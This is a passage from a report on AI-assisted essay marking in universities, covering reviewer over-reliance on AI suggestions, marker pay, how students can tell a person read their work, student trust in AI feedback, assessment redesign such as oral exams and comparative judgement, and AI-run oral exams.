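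Experiencing an aid's errors trains people better than being warned about them. Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong and followed it anyway. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not always enough. A department could do the same by having new reviewers mark essays that AI is known to have underrated, then showing them the AI's marks.

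Some direct evidence supports asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose ingredients to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Across these designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when they got the advice and an explanation immediately. However, they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Markers with 150 essays to finish may also dislike being slowed down.

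None of these experiments involved marking essays, but they suggest that a department should rely more on the order of work and on practice with real errors than on explanations.

### Pay and time for checking

All these arrangements work only if markers have time to follow them. Paying a fixed amount per script gives markers a reason to work quickly, whatever the policy. Buehler took longer over his SOAS script than the fee covered, so he earned about 78 per cent of the intended hourly rate.

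AI could make this worse if a university cuts the fee to match the time it expects to save. Suppose it pays for eight minutes of checking. A reviewer who takes 15 minutes to read an essay and form her own view earns little more than half the intended hourly rate, while one who approves the AI's suggestion after two minutes earns four times the intended rate. The studies described here did not vary markers' pay, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the fee would reward reviewers for approving suggestions without forming their own view, which the review is supposed to prevent.

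A university could reduce this incentive by paying for the hours a full reading takes, and paying separately for any additional reading. It could also require markers to write a sentence of reasons for every mark, including those that match the AI's, so that agreeing takes nearly as much work as disagreeing. A university that can't afford independent marking for all work could reserve it for assessments that count towards a degree and use lighter review for practice work, where the Jisc pilot found using AI to be least risky.

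## How to show students that a person has read their work

A lecturer who spends 20 minutes on an essay and one who approves an AI's draft after two minutes can return feedback that looks the same. Students in OPRAISE's focus groups struggled to tell human comments from AI comments of the same length. Careful reading therefore reassures students only if they have some way of knowing that it happened.

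### Which signs are hard to fake

The table ranks six things that students might take as evidence that a person has read their work, starting with the hardest to produce without reading the work. No experiment has compared them, so the ranking is based on what a marker would have to do to fake each one.

| Sign | How a marker could produce it without reading the essay |
|---|---|
| A short conversation about the essay | Bluff, while the student chooses the questions |
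| A link to the student's earlier work | Give the software her earlier essays as well |
| A recorded message | Read the AI's comments aloud |
| A reply to a written question | Paste the question and the essay into a chatbot |
| A comment on her particular argument | Ask the AI for one |
| A named marker | Let the software add the name |

Specific comments used to be much better evidence that a person had read the work. James Cook University's guide *AI for Feedback* advises staff to replace "Your analysis could be stronger" with a comment that connects the financial data in the student's second table to her conclusion about market trends. This is good advice, because the student learns what to do. But a language model that has the essay can write the specific comment as easily as the vague one, so the comment no longer shows that a person noticed the problem.

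The order in the middle of the table depends on the software. If a university's marking system stores every essay a student has submitted, an AI can refer to last term's work without any effort from the marker. Many universities also mark anonymously, so the marker can't mention earlier work until she has decided the mark. A recording of her scrolling through the essay and talking without a script is much harder to fake than a recording of her reading out a paragraph.

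A conversation is the best evidence because the student can ask why her third section lost marks, and a marker who has seen only a summary will soon run out of answers. But it shows only that the marker has read the essay by the time they meet. If the student books a week ahead, the marker could approve the AI's mark now and read the essay the night before the meeting. Five minutes each for 200 students would also take about 17 hours. A lecturer could instead let any student drop in with questions soon after marking. Few might come, but the lecturer wouldn't know which students to expect, so she would have a reason to read every essay.

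### Feedback as recognition

If the comments are good, a student might not care who read her essay. Corbin, Tai and Flenady (2025), in *Understanding the place and value of GenAI feedback*, argue that she should, because feedback between people involves recognition, the mutual acknowledgement of "agency, vulnerability, and shared humanity". They draw on the philosophers Axel Honneth and Robert Brandom, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

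1. A student may believe that she thinks critically, but she has the standing of a critical thinker only if people who can judge it, such as her teachers, recognise it.
2. A teacher who assesses her essay helps to confirm or deny that standing. The teacher is exposed too, since a poor judgement counts against her own standing as an expert.
3. Each is therefore vulnerable to the other's judgement, and accepting that vulnerability is what makes trust between them possible.
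4. An AI system has no such standing to lose and can't be vulnerable, so it can give the student information but can't recognise her.

Corbin and colleagues call feedback between people "recognitive" and feedback from AI "extra-recognitive". They see some value in the second kind. A student can show a chatbot a bad draft five times without fear of being judged, and they think this practice may give her the confidence to show her work to a teacher. HERDSA's *Why We Still Need Teachers*, a shorter version of the argument by the same three writers, adds that AI suits repeated practice, immediate corrections and technical help.

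This philosophical argument doesn't establish that recognition makes students learn more. The Brazilian school experiment found no clear benefit from adding human graders, although those graders were strangers to the students. Having a human marker doesn't guarantee recognition either. If a lecturer releases AI comments on an essay she hasn't read, she hasn't judged the student or put her own judgement at risk.

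The argument suggests that a university should try to show students that a particular person judged their essay and will answer for the judgement. The marker's name, the weakest sign in the table, is useful for this reason. It is not evidence of reading, but it tells the student whom to question, and a marker who expects questions has more reason to read. *Feedback and GenAI* (2025), a guide from Deakin University's assessment research centre, CRADLE, recommends that teachers use what students have done to point to what they need to do next. A marker who wrote "you weighed the two sources well on page 3, so do the same with the third" would be following this advice and also committing herself to a view that the student could dispute.

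### Markly and the teacher's voice

Software can now imitate a particular teacher's manner. Singapore's education ministry has developed Markly, which drafts feedback on school essays. Geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can use it, and some secondary schools are piloting it in English, history and social studies. According to GovTech, the government's technology agency, the developers interviewed six users and surveyed 71 teachers before combining handwriting recognition with a language model.

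The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* describes how Ghazali Abdul Wahab, lead teacher for English at Canberra Secondary School, uses the AI tool Markly. He first marked three to five scripts in detail and fed them into Markly to teach it his marking style. His third-year class then wrote a social media post and revised it repeatedly, while the tool commented on content and language and explained the errors it found. When a reporter visited in August 2026, the students were on their sixth draft, two weeks after finishing the first. Ghazali said six rounds of marking by hand would have taken "practically a whole term", and he expected to need three weeks with Markly.

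He turned off the grading function because he wanted students to concentrate on improving their work, and he grades the final version himself without AI. He said of the comments, "When students read (the feedback), it feels like I am talking directly to them."

The comments imitate the style of a handful of scripts that Ghazali marked before the students wrote their later drafts, so a familiar phrase on a sixth draft isn't evidence that he has read it. *edCentral* similarly argues that AI feedback in general is personalised but impersonal, because there is no person behind it. The ministry requires teachers to review, edit or reject Markly's suggestions before students see them, but a teacher could review a comment without reading the draft closely. The newspaper doesn't report how long Ghazali spent on each draft. Spending three minutes on each of six drafts from a class of 40 would take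 him 12 hours.

Yet Ghazali is present in other ways. He designed the task, he is in the room while students revise, and he reads and grades their final work. One of his students, 15-year-old Chloe Loh, said that the AI sometimes uses complicated terms, while "Mr Ghazali knows what my weak spots are" and explains them so that she understands. She evidently knows which comments come from software. She is the only student the newspaper quotes, and she doesn't quite share Ghazali's impression that the feedback feels like him.

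His arrangement fits Corbin and colleagues' recommendation to use AI for low-stakes practice and a person for the judgement that counts. It would be much less honest in a large university module where students never meet the marker. The written comments might be their only contact with her, and AI comments in her style would lead them to believe she had read their work when she hadn't. The University of Southampton warns its staff that AI's unusual wording can reveal its use and diminish the marker's own voice. Training the software on her style would solve that problem, but it would also remove one of the few clues students have that AI wrote the comments.

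### What happens when students learn who wrote the feedback

In *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how students' opinions of feedback change when they learn its source. They recruited 91 first- and second-year psychology students from two statistics modules at University College London and analysed the responses of 82. For each student's answer to a homework question, the researchers prepared three short comments. A teaching assistant wrote one, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another, and Claude produced the third by revising the assistant's comment.

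The students rated all three from 1 to 5 without knowing the sources. They then guessed which was which, learned the answer and rated the comments again. They also rated how credible each source was, but only after they knew what it was.

| Comment by | Useful: source hidden | Useful: source known | Genuine: source hidden | Genuine: source known | Credibility of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
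| AI | 4.12 | 4.03 | 4.11 | 3.67 | 3.28 |
| Teaching assistant | 3.17 | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.32 | 4.18 |
| Assistant, revised by AI | 4.03 | 3.99 | 3.82 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

After students learned the source of the comments, only their rating of how genuine (authentic and sincere) the AI's comments seemed clearly changed. It fell by 0.44 points but stayed above the teaching assistant's. Students found the AI's comments about as useful as before. They considered the teaching assistant by far the more credible source, even though they found the assistant's comments the least useful of the three. So students can distrust a source and still think its advice is good.

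Only 32 of the 82 students picked out the AI's comment, and about 27 would have done so by guessing.

Several features of the experiment limit what it shows about essays. The homework had a single correct solution, and Claude had the model answer. Each assistant marked about 30 students' work a week, which may explain the low ratings for human comments. Every student learned whether a person or the AI had written each comment, so there was no comparison group to show how ratings would have changed on a second look without that information. Students who had just tried to spot the AI may also have felt they were supposed to change their minds.

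Other experiments have found a stronger preference for people. In *GenAI or Teacher?*, a paper for a conference in April 2026, 73 university students rated AI and teacher feedback about equally when they didn't know the source, but once they knew, they rated the AI's feedback lower and the teacher's higher. Nazaretsky and colleagues' experiment, with 457 students, had a similar result. Gordon and Walker note that students who mistook AI comments for a person's tended to rate them higher. Believing that a person wrote the comments may have raised the ratings, or the best AI comments may have been the easiest to mistake for a person's.

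Students therefore seem to view AI feedback somewhat less favourably when they are told that AI wrote it, but the size and nature of this effect vary. These results are also based on ratings, which are a poor guide to whether students use the advice. The experiments revealed who had written the comments, but this does not establish who had read the work. A lecturer may read an essay closely and have software write up her notes, or skim it and write every word of the comment herself. Researchers could usefully test whether students mind AI's wording less when they know that their lecturer has read the essay and chosen the mark.

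### What the Jisc pilots told students

Colleges and universities in the Jisc pilots had to tell students that they were taking part and that AI was marking their work, according to Times Higher Education. Participants found it hard to decide how to explain this. They shared ideas in group sessions and developed a "student communication pack" for colleagues, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. The announcement doesn't set out the pack's contents, but Jisc's other accounts of the pilots explain what participants learned about talking to students.

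Jisc's *The Value of Student Consent* (2026) reports that the most effective approach was usually for students' own educators to tell them about the pilot and explain its purpose, procedures and safeguards. Some institutions also held open meetings or set up student panels. Besides asking about data, students worried about fairness, and that AI would replace their teachers or shrink the job market they were about to enter. Participants disagreed about whether consent was a valid legal basis for processing students' work, but some let students opt in or out anyway, to maintain good relations. Jisc is unsure how this would work if AI marking became routine.

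In Jisc's *Formative First* (2026), several institutions reported that students accepted AI more readily as a "learning companion" than as an automated assessor. "Learning companion" is a fair description of a tool like Markly with its grades turned off, but it would be misleading if the tool also suggested the mark.

Jisc's *Ethics, in Principle and Practice* (2026) describes a proposal by a participant from Swansea University to label marked work with traffic-light colours, much as some courses label students' own use of AI. Green could mean that the marker used no AI, and amber that an educator had extensively reviewed and edited AI feedback. Red could mean either that a person had quickly checked the work and the feedback or that no human was involved. The colours are easy to understand, but they show how AI was used more than how much of the work a person read. A student who sees an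 amber label knows that somebody edited her comments, but not whether that person read her whole essay.

### What a truthful statement should contain

Universities' own templates have the same gap. The University of Exeter's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Marking and Feedback*, published in May 2026, requires a human subject expert to read every piece of assessed work and suggests a declaration for students. The declaration states that a human marker has written the feedback with support from AI, followed by boxes to tick for checking spelling, adjusting tone and matching the marking criteria. It ends with an assurance that a human has reviewed and approved all the feedback. It leaves out the rule that matters most to students, which is that an expert must read their work.

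Exeter also wants markers to consider using the declaration well before marking begins, even though it describes what has already happened. Students need a promise before marking and a record afterwards, because a marker who runs out of time may not keep the promise.

Guidance from other universities suggests what a better statement could include. The University of Birmingham, in its *Student-facing Module Statement on AI Marking and Feedback*, asks staff to explain why and how they use AI, confirm that academics remain responsible for the marks, address privacy, and direct students to the university's policy. Southampton's guide adds the criteria the AI uses, how staff check its marks, and what students should do if they are concerned. In three of LSE's seven examples of good practice, students see a demonstration first. Fischer (2025), in *How should assessors use AI for marking and feedback?*,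 sets out draft principles from a workshop of more than 40 students and staff at Warwick. Under these principles, students might receive a summary while the department and external examiners can see the full details.

What is missing from all of these is a plain account of the reading. A truthful record would answer four questions about each piece of work:

- Who read it, and did she read all of it?
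- Did she choose a mark before she saw the AI's?
- What did the AI contribute to the mark and to the comments?
- How can the student ask her about it?

A record of how an essay was marked might read, "Dr Shah read your whole essay and decided your mark before using AI. Copilot then turned her notes into these comments, which she corrected. You can ask her about them on Thursday at two." If the marking had been done differently, the record might read, "AI suggested your mark and wrote these comments. Dr Shah checked the comments but did not read your whole essay." Most universities would be reluctant to send the second version. A university that is reluctant to send it needs to change how it marks, because vaguer wording would not help the student.

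### When the signs replace the reading

Markers may come to treat any sign of reading that a university requires as a separate task. If they must quote each essay twice, they can use software to find the quotations. If they must record a three-minute message for each of 150 students, they will spend seven and a half hours talking, some of which they might otherwise have spent reading. According to Times Higher Education, the Jisc trial's findings include a warning that oversight could shrink to "simply scanning one's eyes over" the work. A marker who does this can still sign a declaration and tick every box on it.

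The label "co-produced" can mislead students about whether a person read their work before the feedback was written. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, students found comments with this label almost as credible as human ones, and the researchers suggest that openly labelled co-production could be a practical compromise. In the experiment, though, a teaching assistant read the work and wrote the comment before the AI improved it. Many institutions do the reverse, with the AI writing a draft for a person to approve. If they use the same label, they are relying on trust that students gave to feedback based on a human reading.

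Students can't check most of this themselves, so the university has to. It can keep the marks that markers record before they see the AI's, and test reviewers with planted errors. It could then tell students the results, for instance that reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors last year. A figure like that might not reassure them, but it would give them better grounds for judging the system than a promise of human oversight.

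Telling students that AI wrote their feedback may make them trust good advice less. One student in a course on creating digital futures told her lecturer that she would be "really upset" if assessors started to use AI, according to Times Higher Education. A lecturer could reasonably worry that such a student would ignore comments that might have improved her next essay.

Not telling students whether AI was used is riskier than telling them. Students may suspect AI whether or not anyone used it. One MBA student who suspected it ran their dissertation feedback through a detection tool. Copeland's concern about AI feedback also covers feedback that students only believe came from AI. In Morris and Maes' experiment, people who were told their feedback came from a human but didn't believe it put in less effort than people who knew from the start that it came from AI, though the claim may not have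 caused the difference. Universities that require students to declare their use of AI would also find it hard to defend hiding their own.

Some loss of trust is justified when a student finds out that nobody read her essay, and she should be able to ask for a person to read it. A lecturer who did read the essay can limit the loss of trust by explaining what she did herself and why she used AI for the rest, and by being available to answer the student's questions.

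## Changing assessments so that staff can read and respond

A lecturer who has time to read only 50 essays can't honestly tell 150 students that she read theirs. AI marking replaces her reading with something quicker. The university could instead set less work, or different work, so that she has time to read and respond to all of it.

### One course, two workloads

Copeland calculates how much a lecturer reads and writes for a single assignment. If 50 economics students write 1,500 words each, and the lecturer reads every essay once and writes 200 words of feedback on it, she reads or writes 85,000 words in total. If the course sets three such essays, the total is 255,000.

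Suppose the course instead sets one essay in two drafts, and each student discusses it with the lecturer for ten minutes. The table allows her 20 minutes to read an essay and write comments and any mark, 12 minutes to mark a second draft of an essay she already knows, and 15 minutes for each conversation, including notes and the changeover between students.

| Work | Three essays | One essay in two drafts, plus a conversation |
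|---|---|---|
| Reading and commenting | 150 × 20 min = 50 hours | 50 × 20 min = 16.7 hours |
| Marking second drafts | None | 50 × 12 min = 10 hours |
| Conversations | None | 50 × 15 min = 12.5 hours |
| Total | 50 hours | 39.2 hours |

The saving of 11 hours depends on these assumptions. If the second draft takes as long as the first, the new course needs 46 hours. If the department also wants two examiners at every conversation, the course needs 58, which is more than the old course needed.

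Checking AI marks on the three essays would be faster than either, taking 20 hours at eight minutes per check. But an average reader needs more than six minutes to read 1,500 words, which leaves less than two to decide whether the mark is right. Without AI, the lecturer could read and mark one essay per student in 17 hours. A department with only 20 hours for marking can therefore choose between a quick check of three essays per student and a full reading of one.

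Setting one essay also has disadvantages. Students cover fewer topics and get less practice, and the module mark rests on less evidence. Unrelated errors partly cancel out over three essays, so a typical error of five marks on each essay shrinks to about three in the average, but with a single essay it stays at five. The department could keep the other two essays as unmarked practice, but some students would probably put less effort into them.

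### Changing the task or changing the instructions

Most proposals for redesigning assessment aim instead to stop students from submitting AI's work as their own. *Talk is cheap* (Corbin, Dawson and Liu, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of change. A discursive change relies on instructions that students can ignore, such as a traffic-light label that permits AI for planning an essay but not for writing it. A structural change alters the task itself, for example by requiring students to explain their essays in person.

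Labels work only if students understand and choose to obey them, and a university can't reliably tell whether they did. Corbin, Dawson and Liu therefore say that labels create an "enforcement illusion". They analysed existing frameworks but did not compare how students behave under each kind of change.

Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, finds the distinction useful but the thesis overstated. He argues that most students probably want to learn and follow the rules, so clear expectations help them, and that discussing those expectations allows shared norms to develop. The objection is fair, because instructions can guide students who are willing to follow them, even though they can't show whether other students have complied.

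Corbin, Dawson and Liu write about students, but the distinction also applies to markers. A policy can tell staff to form their own view before approving an AI's mark, but a busy marker can ignore that instruction as easily as a student can ignore a traffic-light rule. If the course instead requires her to discuss the essay with the student who wrote it, her task itself changes.

### Fewer marked tasks: Sydney and TEQSA

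The University of Sydney has reorganised its assessments around a "two-lane" model. Lane 1 contains secure tasks, which students complete in person under supervision, with AI banned or controlled. Lane 2 contains open tasks, which help students learn and in which staff can't ban AI. The University of New England, also in Australia, planned to introduce a similar model in 2026, according to its *Assessment Architecture and TEQSA*.

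The University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework* gives an idea of how much work a large university marks. In 2024 Sydney offered units of study 6,700 times, with an average of 4.4 assessments each, and students submitted work over 2.2 million times. The framework places secure tasks at milestones in a degree instead of in every unit, because supervision is costly and intrusive.

The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* says that the model will reduce marking "if done well", with fewer exam papers and take-home assignments to mark. It gives no figures, and it warns that the workload for secure tasks is already high and will grow. It suggests that open tasks might be pass/fail, with markers concentrating on feedback. Staff would then spend less time deciding between a 67 and a 68, but they could still have just as much to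 read.

Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, commissioned guidance on these choices from a group of academics. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025), in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, describe three routes and do not require universities to follow any of them:

- **Across the degree:** Staff plan secure tasks together for the whole programme. This may need fewer secure tasks and so free up staff time, but it takes a lot of coordination, and there are few successful examples in flexible degrees.
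- **In every unit:** Each unit has at least one secure task that students must pass. This is quick to introduce, but scheduling and supervising so many tasks is expensive.
- **A mixture:** Staff coordinate secure tasks across some groups of units and keep unit-level tasks elsewhere. This suits complex degrees but may confuse students.

Holding one conversation a year with each student, rather than one in every module, can greatly reduce staff workload. If 500 students each take eight modules a year, 15-minute conversations in every module would take 1,000 hours, while one conversation per student would take 125.

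Sydney's model and the TEQSA guidance are meant to establish what students can do, not to protect markers' judgement. Supervising students doesn't ensure that a person reads what they write. Massachusetts and Texas supervise their school tests, but AI scores most of the essays without a human reading them.

### Questions about submitted work

In its framework, Sydney suggests pairing an open task with a secure one. A student could prepare a presentation with AI and then answer questions about it in person. The same arrangement works for an essay, and of the possible redesigns it has the clearest benefit for both judgement and engagement. The marker has to know the essay to ask good questions, and the student expects to be asked them. The student's answers can also help the marker decide whether an unusual argument is original or confused.

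Some American instructors returned to oral exams in 2026 because of AI. Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, described their thinking to Fortune (2026) as "I need to look my students in the eye." They mainly worried about whether students knew the material, but oral exams also require staff to listen.

Most of the available evidence on oral exams concerns students' experience, examiners' time and consistency between examiners. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) reviews studies of oral exams in computing courses. The studies report positive reactions from students and instructors. In one of them, examining 40 students took 20 hours of a final-exam week. Courses with hundreds of students have used teams of trained teaching assistants and simple pass/fail criteria. This evidence does not show whether staff who talk to students mark essays more accurately.

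#### Reliability

Examiners disagree about spoken answers as well as essays. Challen and Zilles cite research on a British clinical exam for doctors, in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass/fail result in 25. Instructors can make oral exams more consistent by following a tight script, but they then have much less freedom to follow up interesting answers. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) are more optimistic. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, they cite evidence that shared criteria make oral exams more reliable than people assume.

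A department can limit the effect of a student's nerves or charm by giving the conversation less weight in the mark. The lecturer records a mark for the essay before the meeting, then asks every student the same two opening questions and a few about their own argument. She changes the mark only if she can write down what she learned from the answers. However, she can no longer mark anonymously once she knows whose essay she is discussing.

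#### Anxiety and disability

A conversation can disadvantage a student who has a stammer, is deaf, has severe anxiety or is working in a second language. In the studies Challen and Zilles review, students' stress fell after their first oral exam, so an unmarked practice conversation might help. Students could also see the opening questions in advance, or type their answers in a supervised room.

These adjustments help only if they are easy to get. *The off-ramp*, a critique of the two-lane model, argues that the model will reverse progress on inclusive education, because only secure tasks count when a university has to defend its degrees. Lodge and colleagues share some of this concern, and warn that staff may fall back on familiar timed exams, which could worsen existing inequities and narrow what students learn to do.

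#### Large classes

Talking with 500 students takes ten times as long as talking with 50. Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, doubts that assessing students' working process can be reliable outside settings such as Oxford and Cambridge, with small classes and stable relationships. He argues that large courses tend to move the process onto digital platforms, which removes the security it was meant to provide. Boston University's *AI Will Break Assessment Before It Fixes It* (2026) summarises a warning from the information systems scholar Chrysanthos Dellarocas that following students' process may widen the gap between richer and poorer institutions.

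Spreading conversations across a degree eases this problem but doesn't remove it. A university without enough staff to hold any would do better to read fewer essays and read them properly than to promise conversations anyway.

### Drafts, supervised writing and marking together

#### Drafts with responses

When students have to revise their essays, the lecturer's comments can still affect the result. The lecturer also finds out whether the advice worked, which rarely happens when comments come with a final mark. The Michigan trial can't show how much such comments add, because it had no group that revised without feedback.

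Commenting on drafts also has weaknesses. A student can paste the comments into a chatbot and submit the output, which is a reason to discuss the second draft with the student. The lecturer may also favour an essay because it follows her own suggestions, so another marker could read a sample of the final drafts without seeing the comments.

Software can handle some of the intermediate rounds, as Markly did for Ghazali's class. But a lecturer who reads only the last version sees less of how the student's thinking developed.

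#### Supervised writing

When students write in a supervised room, the marker has good reason to believe the words are their own, and can comment on their reasoning without wondering whether it came from a chatbot. Supervised pieces are also usually shorter. A 600-word answer takes about two and a half minutes to read, compared with about six for 1,500 words.

Rooms, invigilators and adjustments for disabled students add to the cost of supervised writing. Sydney ran about 1,900 exams in 2024, with more than 220,000 student sittings, so a university that replaced much of its coursework with supervised writing would need far more space and staff. Supervised writing would also test different abilities, because students have little chance in an hour to search for sources or abandon a bad idea.

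#### Marking with the student present

A lecturer could go further and mark each essay with the student present. She reads a section aloud, says what she thinks of it, and asks what the student meant. She can hardly approve an AI's mark without reading the work, and the student sees her read it. If each meeting takes 25 minutes and replaces written comments, marking 50 essays would take about 21 hours, compared with 17 for ordinary marking.

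The student's presence may also affect the mark, since many people would find it harder to give a 48 to someone sitting next to them. The lecturer could discuss the essay in the meeting and settle the mark afterwards, or have a colleague mark it anonymously beforehand. A university should test whether marks rise under this arrangement before using it for work that counts towards a degree.

### Comparative judgement

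In comparative judgement, markers don't give marks at all. Each judge sees two essays and chooses the better one, and software combines many such choices into a scale. The usual statistical model gives each essay a quality score and assumes that the probability of a judge preferring essay A to essay B is:

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of essays A and B. If the scores are equal, judges should choose each essay half the time. If A's score is one unit higher, they should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The software finds the scores that best fit the judges' actual choices.

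Comparative judgement suits knowledge that markers find hard to put into words, because they only have to recognise the better of two essays. They also see no suggested mark that could anchor them. Several judges see each essay, so one severe marker has less influence. The result is a ranking, so staff still have to decide where a First begins, usually by including essays whose standard they have already agreed.

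Comparative judgement takes many comparisons to produce a reliable scale. In 2019 Verhavert and colleagues pooled results from 49 exercises and estimated that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Comparing each of 50 essays 12 times takes 300 decisions, because each decision involves two essays. Reading both essays in full each time would take about 63 hours. Judges who spent four minutes on each decision would need 20 hours, but they would not have time to finish both essays.

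Comparative judgement also produces no comments, so on its own it does little to show students that someone has engaged with their work. It seems better suited to agreeing standards across a department than to marking every assignment. Staff could compare 20 essays from last year before marking starts, which would also give new markers practice. If AI made most of the comparisons to save time, the department would again have to check whether its choices were right.

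### What to leave to software

Staff will have more time for essays if software marks the work that needs little judgement. In *AI for Marking*, Islam lists quizzes, programming tests, numerical problems and tightly constrained short answers. Conventional rule-based software can mark all of these. Language models could also comment on practice paragraphs and early drafts, when students still have time to recover from poor advice.

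Two conditions should apply. The tasks must be low-stakes in total as well as individually, since ten quizzes worth 5 per cent each decide half the module mark. Staff also shouldn't treat the scores as proof of learning unless they supervise the quizzes, because the University of Sydney reports that browser plug-ins can answer online quizzes undetected.

Using the time saved for oral exams, as OPRAISE suggests, is probably the best case for combining automation with redesign. In the invented course, automating 12.5 hours of quiz marking would free enough time for all 50 conversations. But the university would have to timetable those hours for the conversations, or it might give the lecturer more students instead.

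### Oral exams conducted by AI

AI can also conduct the conversation, which makes oral exams affordable for very large classes. Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe Ipeirotis's voice-agent exams at NYU, which 36 students took in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. The agent asked about each student's project and a case from the course. Three AI models scored each transcript separately, then read one another's assessments and revised their scores, and one of them produced the final grade. Grading cost less than a dollar per exam. A single human examiner would have spent about 13 hours on the first set of interviews and 19 on the second.

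About two-thirds of the students who answered a survey thought the exam tested their actual understanding, but 83 per cent of the first group and 63 per cent of the second found it more stressful than a written exam. Some students with accommodations for anxiety found the AI less stressful than ordinary exams, while one international student struggled to express ideas in English under pressure. Some students found the first version's voice, which was cloned from a professor, condescending. That version also asked several questions at once in 31 per cent of its questioning turns, which fixes reduced to 11 per cent.

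Staff can still learn what students misunderstand when AI does the marking. On this exam, the first group averaged only 1.94 out of 4 for designing experiments, so the instructors gave the topic more class time, and the next group averaged 2.70.

The checks on the grades raise familiar problems, however. All three models agreed on 29 per cent of the individual criterion scores in the first group before they saw one another's scores, and on 74 per cent afterwards. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models were responding to evidence in the transcripts but accept they can't rule out anchoring.

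The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first 36 exams. The instructor's grades were closest to those of the most lenient model, but after reading the quotations that the stricter models had cited, the instructor conceded that most of the stricter scores were right. The quotations may have revealed real weaknesses, or the instructor may have been influenced by the suggested marks. The comparison was informal and can't distinguish between these explanations.

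For later exams, Ipeirotis and Rizakos propose that a person review cases where the models disagree by more than a set amount. In the second group, this rule would flag one exam out of 37. It could miss an error that the models share in the other 36 exams, and no one would be required to read what those students said in their half hour of talking.

Challen and Zilles describe an 11-person course on AI literacy in which students held typed conversations with an AI examiner. The conversations were for practice and did not affect course grades. The system had passed all 619 automated checks on simulated students. The instructor was busy developing the course and reviewed none of the real transcripts during the semester.

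A different AI model later re-graded the 40 graded attempts. The original system had given 20 of them the top grade, and the second model gave it to two. Re-grading with the original model also produced much stricter results, so the main cause was apparently that the system graded students during the conversation. The examiner sometimes gave away part of the answer in its follow-up questions, and the system then credited the student with knowing it.

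This doesn't prove that the stricter grades were right. When Challen and Zilles independently graded ten of the transcripts, they gave the same grade to only six, and the original grades were at the lenient end of the range of their own grades. They now plan to grade the whole transcript at the end and send disagreements to an instructor. Still, a possible fault in the top grades went unnoticed for a semester because nobody was reading the transcripts.

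AI-run exams don't fully stop students misusing AI either. The NYU students took theirs at home and recorded themselves on a webcam. The University of Sydney classes any oral exam held by video call as an open task. It has shown its staff how AI can assist a student during one (University of Sydney, 2025).

A lecturer could restore human judgement by reading every transcript before seeing the AI's grade. If people speak at about 150 words a minute, a 22-minute exam produces up to 3,300 words, which take about 14 minutes to read. In about the same time, she could have a ten-minute conversation with the student and write notes on it.
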